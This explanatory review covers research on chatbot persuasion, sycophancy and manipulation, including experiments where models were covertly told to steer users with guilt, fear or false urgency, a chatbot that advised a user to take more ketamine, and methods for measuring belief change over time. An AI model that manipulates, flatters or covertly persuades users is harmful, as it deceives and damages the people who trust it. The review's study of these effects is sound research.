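Dohnány and colleagues give several reasons why people with mental health problems may be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it won't reject them, and so may have fewer chances to test their ideas on other people. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also more likely to be lonely. These points come mostly from research on the conditions themselves, not from studies of people who became deluded while using chatbots.

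Lopez noticed that spiralists often used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, a brain injury or a neurodevelopmental condition such as autism, or were interested in mysticism. To her surprise, romantic or sexual role-play with AI did not seem to matter. But she had no comparison group, so she could not tell whether these traits were more common among spiralists than among other people who post on similar forums.

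Not everyone affected has a psychiatric history. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no previous mental illness, who started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, took more ketamine. He was evidently already taking the drug, so he had a risk factor despite having no diagnosis.

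It is harder to judge what a chatbot contributed to a delusion when the user was already vulnerable. People have long had delusions about radio and television, and the technology may have supplied the content of those delusions without causing them. In 1960, a man on the verge of psychosis might have believed that a newsreader was sending him messages, but the newsreader would not have answered his questions about them. A chatbot does reply, and the feedback-loop account depends on those replies. An experiment that randomly gave people at risk either an agreeable chatbot or a sceptical one could settle the question, but running it would be unethical.

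### Rare effects among very many users

Chatbots could be much less dangerous than a coercive group to the average person who encounters them and still harm more people in total, because they reach far more people than any workshop. A harm that affected one person in a thousand would have struck about one of the workshop guests Barker followed in 1979, and she could easily have missed it. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applying the same rate to chatbot users and saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

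Scale also makes problems easier to fix. A company can release one update that changes how its chatbot replies to everyone, while a reformer inside a religious movement would have to persuade its leaders and members one at a time.

But with so many users, coincidences will be common too. By late 2025 the Human Line Project had recorded almost 300 delusional spirals. If, for illustration, one person in 5,000 developed psychosis each year, there would be 140,000 cases a year among 700 million users even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would talk to a chatbot about their new beliefs. So even several thousand reports wouldn't show that chatbots make delusions more common. To find that out, researchers would need to know how often delusions develop in similar people who use chatbots less or not at all.

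## What tests of a single conversation measure

Researchers can easily assign people at random to different chatbots for a ten-minute conversation, but keeping such an experiment going for a year is much harder. Nearly all experiments on single conversations share the same basic design.

### The before-and-after design

A participant, usually someone who takes surveys for pay, reads a statement such as "the minimum wage should rise" and rates her agreement from 0 to 100. She then chats for about ten minutes with a model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rates the statement again. A control group also rates the statement twice, but does something else in between, such as chatting about a neutral subject. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' changes in rating.

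Suppose the average rating rises from 40 to 53 among people who talked to the persuasive model, and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The model's effect is then 10 points, the difference between the two increases. The other three points might come from second thoughts, or from regression to the mean, in which people whose first answer was unusually low for them give a more typical one the second time.

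The meaning of the result depends on what the control group did. Comparison with a neutral chat measures the effect of the arguments, while comparison with reading one-sided text measures what conversation adds to reading. The average can also hide differences between people, since an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

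### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this design to measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative moves, and efficacy is how far its messages change what people believe or do. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Some participants considered a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and some chose between two invented food supplements.

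About a third of the participants read flip cards that favoured one option. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had been secretly instructed to steer them towards an option. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics on half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or make things up. Everyone then had a chance to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus to try the supplement.

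The researchers looked for eight manipulative moves, which they call cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- running down other people or groups
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had only the covert goal.

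On policy, both versions of Gemini changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did. The version told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other, but did no better. In the finance experiments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening a preference people already had, but no better at reversing one or at getting people to invest their bonus. On health, it reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening health preferences, perhaps partly because the health cards quoted supposed focus-group reviews, which people seem to have found unusually convincing.

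Individual cues also had mixed results. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when Gemini raised doubts about their surroundings or disparaged other people. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. These correlations are hard to interpret because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped persuade them a little.

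A test that only counts manipulative patterns cannot show how much influence a chatbot has, because a company could remove two-thirds of its chatbot's guilt trips and leave it just as persuasive. The count is still useful as a measure of process harm. A high efficacy score does not prove manipulation, because efficacy also includes people who changed their minds because of a good argument.

Beliefs and actions did not always change together. Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to some action on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Results from Britain and the United States were often similar, but those from India nearly always differed from both, so a test in one country may not predict the results in another.

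### How Google uses the results

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

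The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Early warning tests estimate how close a model is to that level. If the results cross an alert threshold, the company investigates further and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but the company may instead move the threshold if it judges the model is still far from the critical level. Google can release a model that reaches the critical level only if the company decides that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

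King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the manipulation level exploratory and says the company bases its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on experiments like Akbulut and colleagues'. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which somebody uses a model against other people. A chatbot that slowly draws a user into a false belief without anyone intending it does not fit that category well.

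### Hidden incentives and what happens when people see them

Political arguments are a poor model of everyday advice, in which users may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* studied 1,035 people in Britain and the United States who asked GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as loneliness, investing or privacy. In most conditions the model had a hidden incentive, which was either harmful, such as selling a paid product, or meant to benefit the user. The resulting dataset is called PUPPET.

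They first checked whether existing automated tests for manipulation could identify the conversations that had changed people's beliefs most. Almost none could. The best was a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, but its correlation with the size of the change was only 0.14, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. These tests may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which is their intended purpose.

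The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, much higher than in the manipulation tests, but the predictions were still wrong by 14 to 17 points on average. The median participant's rating hardly changed, but the standard deviation was about 22 points, so some people's ratings changed a lot. Predicting the average change for everyone would have given a root mean square error of about 22 points, compared with 20 for the best model. Some of that model's accuracy may also have come from knowing the first rating, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Telling the models about each person's background and personality did not consistently improve their predictions.

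A follow-up experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist manipulation better when they can see it happening. The 488 American participants sought advice from a Gemini model that was secretly promoting a harmful belief. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply, and labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see the relevant words, the name of the tactic and the incentive behind it. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal in the ordinary chat, but only 3.3 points in the chat with the warning and labels.

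The 12-point difference is large, but 15.3 points is not a typical effect of a chatbot. Smith and colleagues used the statements that had produced the biggest changes in PUPPET and offered people topics on which their first ratings were low. Regression to the mean would probably have raised some of those ratings anyway. It is also unclear whether people learned to recognize the tactics or stopped trusting the chatbot. To find out, researchers could give one group only a general warning and show another group false labels on honest advice.

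The labels were reliable because they came from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply. When two researchers labelled the same 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with either of them. A company could not easily get reliable labels for a chatbot that flatters people without planning to.

People who talked longer did not change their beliefs more, but everyone sent between seven and ten messages, so this is weak evidence about someone who sends thousands. The warning also came within minutes, far sooner than David Molko learned who his hosts were. Nobody has tested whether labels would work on a person who has trusted a chatbot for months.

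### The large political experiments

The biggest experiments have used political issues, partly because it is easy to find people who disagree about them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Conversations with people averaged nine minutes and shifted their views by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise this to 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

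Facts were more persuasive than psychological techniques. Models moved people by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence, and by 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to a person's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point. This counts against the common fear that a chatbot persuades mainly by exploiting what it knows about someone, although the personalisation drew on only a few survey answers, much less than a person might confide over months.

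The extra facts were often wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers asked it for more information. The false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded, though, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Some later spent about eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them. The table gives average effects compared with a neutral chat.

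| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

Limiting the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and removed its advantage over the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the volume of information matters, but the limits also made the AI's messages shorter and slower, so the number of claims may not fully explain the result. Participants were poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

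People may have been right to change their minds after hearing more evidence, in which case much of the effect is fair persuasion. Or they may have been unable to check 37 claims in 15 minutes and taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Either way, an evaluator who looked only for guilt, fear and flattery could pass a chatbot that overwhelmed its users with plausible but false claims.

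Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give a reason to be cautious about the role of information. They tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues. They measured how many people ended up on the chatbot's side, so their figures are not comparable with points on a 100-point scale. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition. Compared with a video on an unrelated subject, chatbots won over about 20 more people in every 100, and a campaign video won over about 13 or 14 more. But the campaign video lasted a minute at most, while the conversations had a median of seven exchanges.

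Chen and colleagues told models to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, but found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, while GPT-5's effect fell from about 20 people in every 100 to 11. Telling a model to use more facts evidently does not reliably make it more persuasive. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as call their representative, and conversations with more urging changed more minds. The urging did not necessarily cause this, because people who are already changing their minds may invite such suggestions.

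### How much of the effect lasts

Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some people again a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The follow-up to the debating experiments took place 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

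The 1.9 points remaining after ten months suggest that most of the fading happens early and a small part of the effect lasts much longer, since an effect that shrank by 60 per cent every month would be almost gone by then. However, the two follow-ups involved different models and people.

Effects on behavior faded as well. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

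Sceptics can fairly say that a change of 1.9 points is too small to worry about, and that it fits what happened to the Western prisoners' beliefs after their release. But the participants in these experiments talked to the persuader about the subject only once or a few times, so the results don't measure the effect of talking every evening.

### What the design leaves out

If every conversation left a lasting change of 1.9 points and these changes added up, fifty conversations would move a person 95 points, almost the whole scale. If the later conversations added nothing to the first, the total would still be 1.9. Both extremes are unlikely, but an experiment with one conversation cannot measure how much later ones add. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

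The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers, and fifteen minutes is too short to form the kind of friendship that Lofland and Stark saw among recruits. A user who has confided in a chatbot for months may accept a claim from it that he would have questioned on the first day. Or he may have caught it in so many mistakes that he discounts most of what it tells him.

Participants were paid, and some had to send a minimum number of messages. Outside an experiment, a bored or irritated person closes the app. Laboratory results may therefore overstate a chatbot's effect on the average user and understate its effect on the few who keep coming back. If Barker had paid every workshop guest to stay for a month, she would have learned how the lectures affected a typical guest, but not how they affected the kind of person who chose to stay. People's exposure to persuasive content in ordinary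 use also tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each message. A moderately persuasive chatbot that someone uses for two hours a day could influence them more than a highly persuasive one they try once.

Finally, a rating of one statement doesn't measure changes in whom a person listens to. Suppose the man who suspects his brother rates his suspicion at 62 before an evening's conversation and 63 after it. During the conversation he decides not to ring his aunt, who knows that his brother had been paying their mother's bills. The test would record the one-point change but not this decision, which may do more to sustain his suspicion than anything the chatbot told him that night. Researchers could ask people before and after a chat whom they would consult next, much as Galanter asked workshop guests how close they felt to people outside the church. But they would have to follow the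 man for weeks to find out whether he stops ringing his aunt.

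## Measuring belief change in people over weeks

Researchers would have to keep in touch with the man for weeks to find out whether he stops ringing his aunt. Several teams have recently followed hundreds or thousands of people in studies lasting from five days to about three months.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could quietly change its users' politics. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Everyone spent the first four weeks using an ordinary version for tasks such as planning trips, to get familiar with the chatbot before any persuasion began. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

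The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, and to argue its case in a sentence or two. The other two groups kept the ordinary version. At the end, one of them, a group of 632 people, also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

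Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread used to compare effects across different scales, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, covert argument shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The covert effect on the overall scale is only just distinguishable from zero, because its standard error, the typical size of chance error in an estimate, was 0.018.

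The comparison slightly overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it when they found that the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect had faded to 40 per cent in a month, roughly as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would have been about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

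This is largely because people seldom heard the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but the chatbot still never mentioned basic income to 40 per cent of the covert group. When it did, the sentences naming the subject typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

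### The effect on the people it reached

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over people who heard the argument and people who did not. It would be a mistake to compare these two sets of people directly, since someone who often chats about jobs and money may differ politically from someone who asks for recipes. Velez and colleagues used a standard correction instead. Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing against their view by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, then:

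effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

The division depends on two assumptions. The first is that the instructions did not prevent any persuasive conversations that people would have had with the ordinary chatbot. This is safe, because the ordinary chatbot hardly ever argued against a person's view of universal basic income. The second is that the instructions changed opinions only through the conversations the researchers counted. They did not count vague mentions that took no clear side, and if some of those also changed minds, 0.07 SD is too high. The figure is also an average for people who mostly heard the argument once or a few times, so it cannot be scaled up to predict the effect of hearing it every day.

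More exposure also did not have more effect. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further, and weekly ratings showed no growth in the effect over the eight weeks. In an unplanned comparison, the effect was about 0.10 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had done so within a week. Perhaps each mention had a small effect that wore off in days, so the effects did not accumulate.

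Some people in the covert group noticed the persuasion. The group was 0.13 SD more inclined than users of the ordinary version to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. The researchers had warned all participants at the start that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers would be.

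All this is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift its users' politics just by changing a chatbot's instructions. We learn less from it about delusional spirals, because these voters heard about universal basic income two or three times on average, in conversations about something else, from a chatbot that disagreed with them. The man who suspects his brother raises the subject himself every evening, with a chatbot that agrees with him.

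### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

The trial of about 3,500 people that Gausen described was two experiments, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In one, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, another 1,506 people talked to it in one session and answered a survey a month later.

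The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes a language model warmer when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. At the warm end, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or government policy.

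At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. People's sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, so it may not reflect steadily growing attachment. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off.

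After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions were also 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious or have feelings. Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 0.9 points and could easily have been due to chance. This is one of the better signs that repeated conversations can change a belief when a single conversation does not, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. The warm settings also made the model more sycophantic, so it is unclear whether warmth or sycophancy caused the change. Kirk and colleagues also ran weekly tests of moral persuasion, but left those results for a separate paper.

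*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful. The two personalised versions did no better on either measure, so over five days the user's own memory of the conversations may matter more than the chatbot's.

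### How to follow a belief over time

A belief trajectory is a series of repeated measurements of a person's stated belief, which lets researchers see how the belief changed as well as where it ended. The table shows three invented users who rate their suspicion of a relative from 0 to 100 every week. The slope is the average change per week, found by fitting a straight line to the ratings.

| User | Weekly ratings | Change from first to last | Slope per week |
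|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40, 43, 47, 50, 53, 57, 60 | +20 | +3.4 |
| Ben | 40, 41, 39, 40, 59, 61, 60 | +20 | +4.3 |
| Carla | 40, 52, 58, 55, 49, 44, 41 | +1 | −0.8 |

Surveys given only at the start and end would not distinguish Anna from Ben and would miss Carla's episode. Anna's path is what we would expect from gradual influence. Something probably happened to Ben in the fourth week, and researchers should ask him what it was before they blame the chatbot. The slopes alone are misleading for Ben and Carla, so researchers should also plot the ratings.

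Real answers are much noisier than these. The usual statistical model treats each rating as the sum of the person's starting level, their own slope multiplied by the number of weeks, and random error. Suppose the random error typically moves a rating by 10 points. With five weekly ratings, the standard error of one person's slope is about 3.2 points a week, which would hide a real drift of 2 points a week. With nine, it falls to about 1.3. Asking several questions about the same belief also helps, because it reduces the error in each week's score. The model pulls extreme individual slopes towards the average, since many are extreme by chance.

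Kirk and colleagues used individual slopes to look for people who came to like the chatbot less while missing it more, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They found it in 23 per cent of people. But they counted any rise or fall, however slight, so we would expect about 25 per cent if both slopes were pure noise. Their comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of policy conversations with a cold one.

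Researchers could also miss a change in belief if they ask each week only which side people are on, and not how sure they are. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, tested whether GPT-4 could make people more or less sure of their existing political views. GPT-4 made them less sure, for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more sure. This counts somewhat against the idea that agreement from a chatbot always hardens a belief, although political discussions with a researcher's chatbot are very different from nightly talks about a family quarrel.

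### Compared with what?

The man's suspicion might have grown over the summer even without the chatbot. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers need to know how suspicion changed, on average, among similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included most of the useful comparisons in one trial. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no conversations. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one shows what flattery adds, and comparing the neutral one with no chatbot shows the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. Velez and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot, so they could not tell whether the ordinary version had also influenced people's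 politics. Akbulut and colleagues also had no group that only filled in the surveys, so they could not separate the effect of five days of conversation from the effect of five days of answering questions about it.

Even a "no chatbot" baseline varies with what people do instead. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot can look harmful or helpful depending on what it replaces. He criticises how people have interpreted a well-known study of sycophancy, in which one of the comparison chatbots had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people with a grievance don't seek out such a harsh critic, but tell a husband or a friend, who may flatter them more than a chatbot would.

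For the man, the chatbot might be replacing his aunt, a cousin who has always disliked his brother, or an evening of brooding alone. Replacing the aunt would probably do him harm, while replacing the cousin might do him good. Tappin recommends using methods from social media research, such as diaries of how people spend their time and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. He also points out that the EU's AI Act includes a test of whether manipulation led someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, but neither the Act nor its guidelines specify the alternative.

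His argument is right about outcome harm but does not settle process harm. If a chatbot invents evidence against the brother, it has treated the man badly even if his cousin would have done the same.

A fair comparison is harder to find for people who have already used a chatbot for a year. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot to talk to once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companion. Researchers may therefore be able to learn about established relationships by watching new ones form. But about a quarter of the participants dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who took to the new chatbot most easily.

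### Drop-out, repeated questions and late effects

People leave long studies, as they do religious movements, and those who leave may be the ones whose beliefs changed most. Suppose a chatbot shifts the beliefs of 100 people in a group of 1,000 by 1 SD and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.1 SD. If those 100 come to distrust researchers and stop answering, the measured effect is zero.

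*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a collection of persuasive conversations between Italians and chatbots, registered 2,644 people, of whom 814 finished all four weekly sessions and 770 passed the quality checks. The other studies kept a much larger share of their participants. About 90 per cent of those who began Kirk and colleagues' four-week study finished it, and 81 per cent of each of Velez and colleagues' groups answered the final survey. Equal response rates are reassuring, but the groups could still lose different kinds of people. A persuasive chatbot might drive away its critics, for example, while an ordinary one loses people who are bored. Velez and colleagues therefore also checked that the people who answered were similar across the groups.

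The researchers assigned people to groups only after the first four weeks, when many of the 4,423 who enrolled had already become inactive. This made the comparison between groups cleaner, but the result applies only to people who keep using a new chatbot for a month. Researchers should report how many people enrolled as well as how many they randomised, and should try to get a final answer from everyone who leaves. They should also treat leaving as a result, because outside a paid study it limits how much influence a chatbot can have.

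Asking the same question repeatedly can change the answer. If a survey asks the man every week whether his brother is a thief, he may think about it more often, or he may repeat last week's number to seem consistent. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, varied when people rated their belief, in case rating it straight after explaining it had distorted earlier results. The researchers were also concerned that a statement could include a person's reasons for the belief. If the man becomes less sure that "my brother stole the money because he hid the bank statements", he may only have given up the part about the bank statements.

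It helps to hide the important question among others and to ask every group the same questions on the same days. Researchers can also randomly choose some people to answer only at the beginning and the end. If their final answers match those of people who answered every week, the weekly questions probably had little effect on people's answers.

Measuring again after the conversations stop can show whether the change depended on them. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly played up its benefits for mental health. These people moved 0.17 SD further towards the favourable view than people whose chatbot gave both sides. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Stopping at three weeks would have made the effect look fairly durable. *Brief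 chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)* bases its claim of lasting change on a follow-up with 47 people after about two weeks.

A belief can cause harm even if it later fades, as most of the Western prisoners' new beliefs did. For people who never stop talking to the chatbot, how quickly a belief would fade after they stopped may hardly matter. A good study would measure the belief during the conversations, a few weeks after they end, and again several months later.

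### Why an average can miss rare harm

If one user in 1,000 moves 2 SD towards a harmful belief and nobody else moves, the average moves 0.002 SD.

A study has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. Velez and colleagues achieved a standard error of 0.018 SD, so the smallest effect they had that chance of detecting was about 0.05 SD, 25 times the effect the harm would produce. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so detecting the harm would take 25 × 25, or 625, times as many people, which is about 1.6 million instead of 2,566. A finding of "no significant effect" from any existing trial is therefore compatible with severe harm to a few users.

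Researchers could count the people whose beliefs change a lot instead of averaging everyone, but they might not find any. If the rate is one in 1,000, a group of 1,422 people has about a one-in-four chance of containing no cases. Measurement noise would also produce false cases. If two ratings of the same belief correlate at 0.8, which is fairly high for a single survey question, about 8 people in 10,000 will seem to have moved 2 SD in a given direction when their beliefs haven't changed. These false cases would be nearly as common as the real ones, and a trial would need tens of thousands of people in each group to tell them apart by counting.

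Interviewing everyone whose ratings jump would remove many of the false alarms. Researchers can also compare people who have been through a delusional spiral with similar people who have not, to see whether the two groups had used chatbots differently. This is much cheaper than a huge trial but provides weaker evidence, because someone who is becoming deluded may use a chatbot more as a result. Only the companies have enough users to run a trial that large, and they could test whether a less sycophantic version of a chatbot reduces the number of serious cases.

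Researchers should not use the possibility of rare harm to dismiss all evidence against the theory. If the harm is too rare for a trial to detect, the trial does not support the claim that it exists either. That claim has to rest on other evidence, such as the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied.

### What to measure besides the belief

The research on coercive groups suggests four other outcomes.

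Whom a person consults is the easiest thing to measure. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. Shi, Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). Those who had personal conversations became more inclined to choose AI for discussing personal matters and less inclined to choose a human. Impersonal conversations had no such effect. Akbulut and colleagues found that people became less comfortable asking others for advice after using either of two chatbots, but not after using a third, which relied on the questionnaire.

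These are stated preferences, and people may not act on them. It would be better to ask the man each week whom he spoke to about the will, or to have him keep a diary. The results also don't support the idea that flattery turns people against their relatives straight away. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants put more blame on the other person in a conflict.

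Researchers could also measure whether people can still state the opposing case. The prisoners Lifton studied had to treat doubt as a personal fault, and someone who has learned to do that may lose the ability to describe the other side fairly. Researchers could ask the man to write down what his brother would say in his own defence, then have people who do not know which chatbot he used rate the answer. A rise in the man's confidence over three months is more worrying if his account of his brother's case gets worse over the same period.

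Researchers should test participants' reasoning without the chatbot's help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation (2025)*, a month-long study, found that people's rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent, but their independent reasoning did not measurably improve. Agreement may have been sensible if the AI was usually right, but people would still be badly placed to notice when it was wrong.

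Zablocki proposed measuring how hard it is to leave a group by the size of the bribe a member would need. Researchers can do nearly the same with a chatbot by asking users how much money they would want to give it up for a month, then paying some of them to do so. The price will partly reflect how useful the chatbot is, so a programmer who needs it for work might ask for a lot. It would be more telling if the price rose faster among people with a warm chatbot than among people with an equally capable cold one. Kirk and colleagues tried a smaller version of this at the end of their study, when they told people that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice as high as after a single session.

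The last outcome to measure is whether people endorse a change in their beliefs once they know how it came about. David Molko was angry when he learned whose farm he was on, and a user might be angry too after reading the chatbot's secret instructions. Researchers could show people those instructions and a summary of how their ratings had changed, then ask whether they are content with the change. They should measure the belief again a few weeks later.

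Telling people they have been manipulated, to see whether they give up their new beliefs, is also a form of persuasion. Former members' accounts of the Unification Church depended partly on whom they had talked to after leaving. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning who got a warning before the conversation. In one study, some people were also told the chatbot's motives. Randomly assigning who sees the chatbot's instructions after the conversation could work too, if the test included people who had used an honest chatbot. If they also gave up their new beliefs after reading its instructions, the disclosure would be causing general distrust, and giving up a belief would be weak evidence of manipulation.

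### The ethical limit

It would be unethical to spend three months trying to convince someone that his brother is a thief, so experiments test beliefs that do little harm, with chatbots that behave better than the worst ones in the published logs. Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which reasonable people disagree, and in their social media test they instructed the chatbot to stop advocating if a user seemed distressed. When Akbulut and colleagues saw their chatbot heightening people's emotions in a pilot, they changed its instructions before the main study. This was clearly right, but it removed something they might have wanted to measure.

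Other studies have exposed participants to more risk. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which flattery could do some damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Kirk and colleagues encouraged attachment on purpose. They gave every user a button to report harm and end the session, explained the research at the end and provided advice about relationships with AI. Nobody used the button except to report technical faults. That is a good sign, but a person who is slowly becoming dependent may not think there is anything to report.

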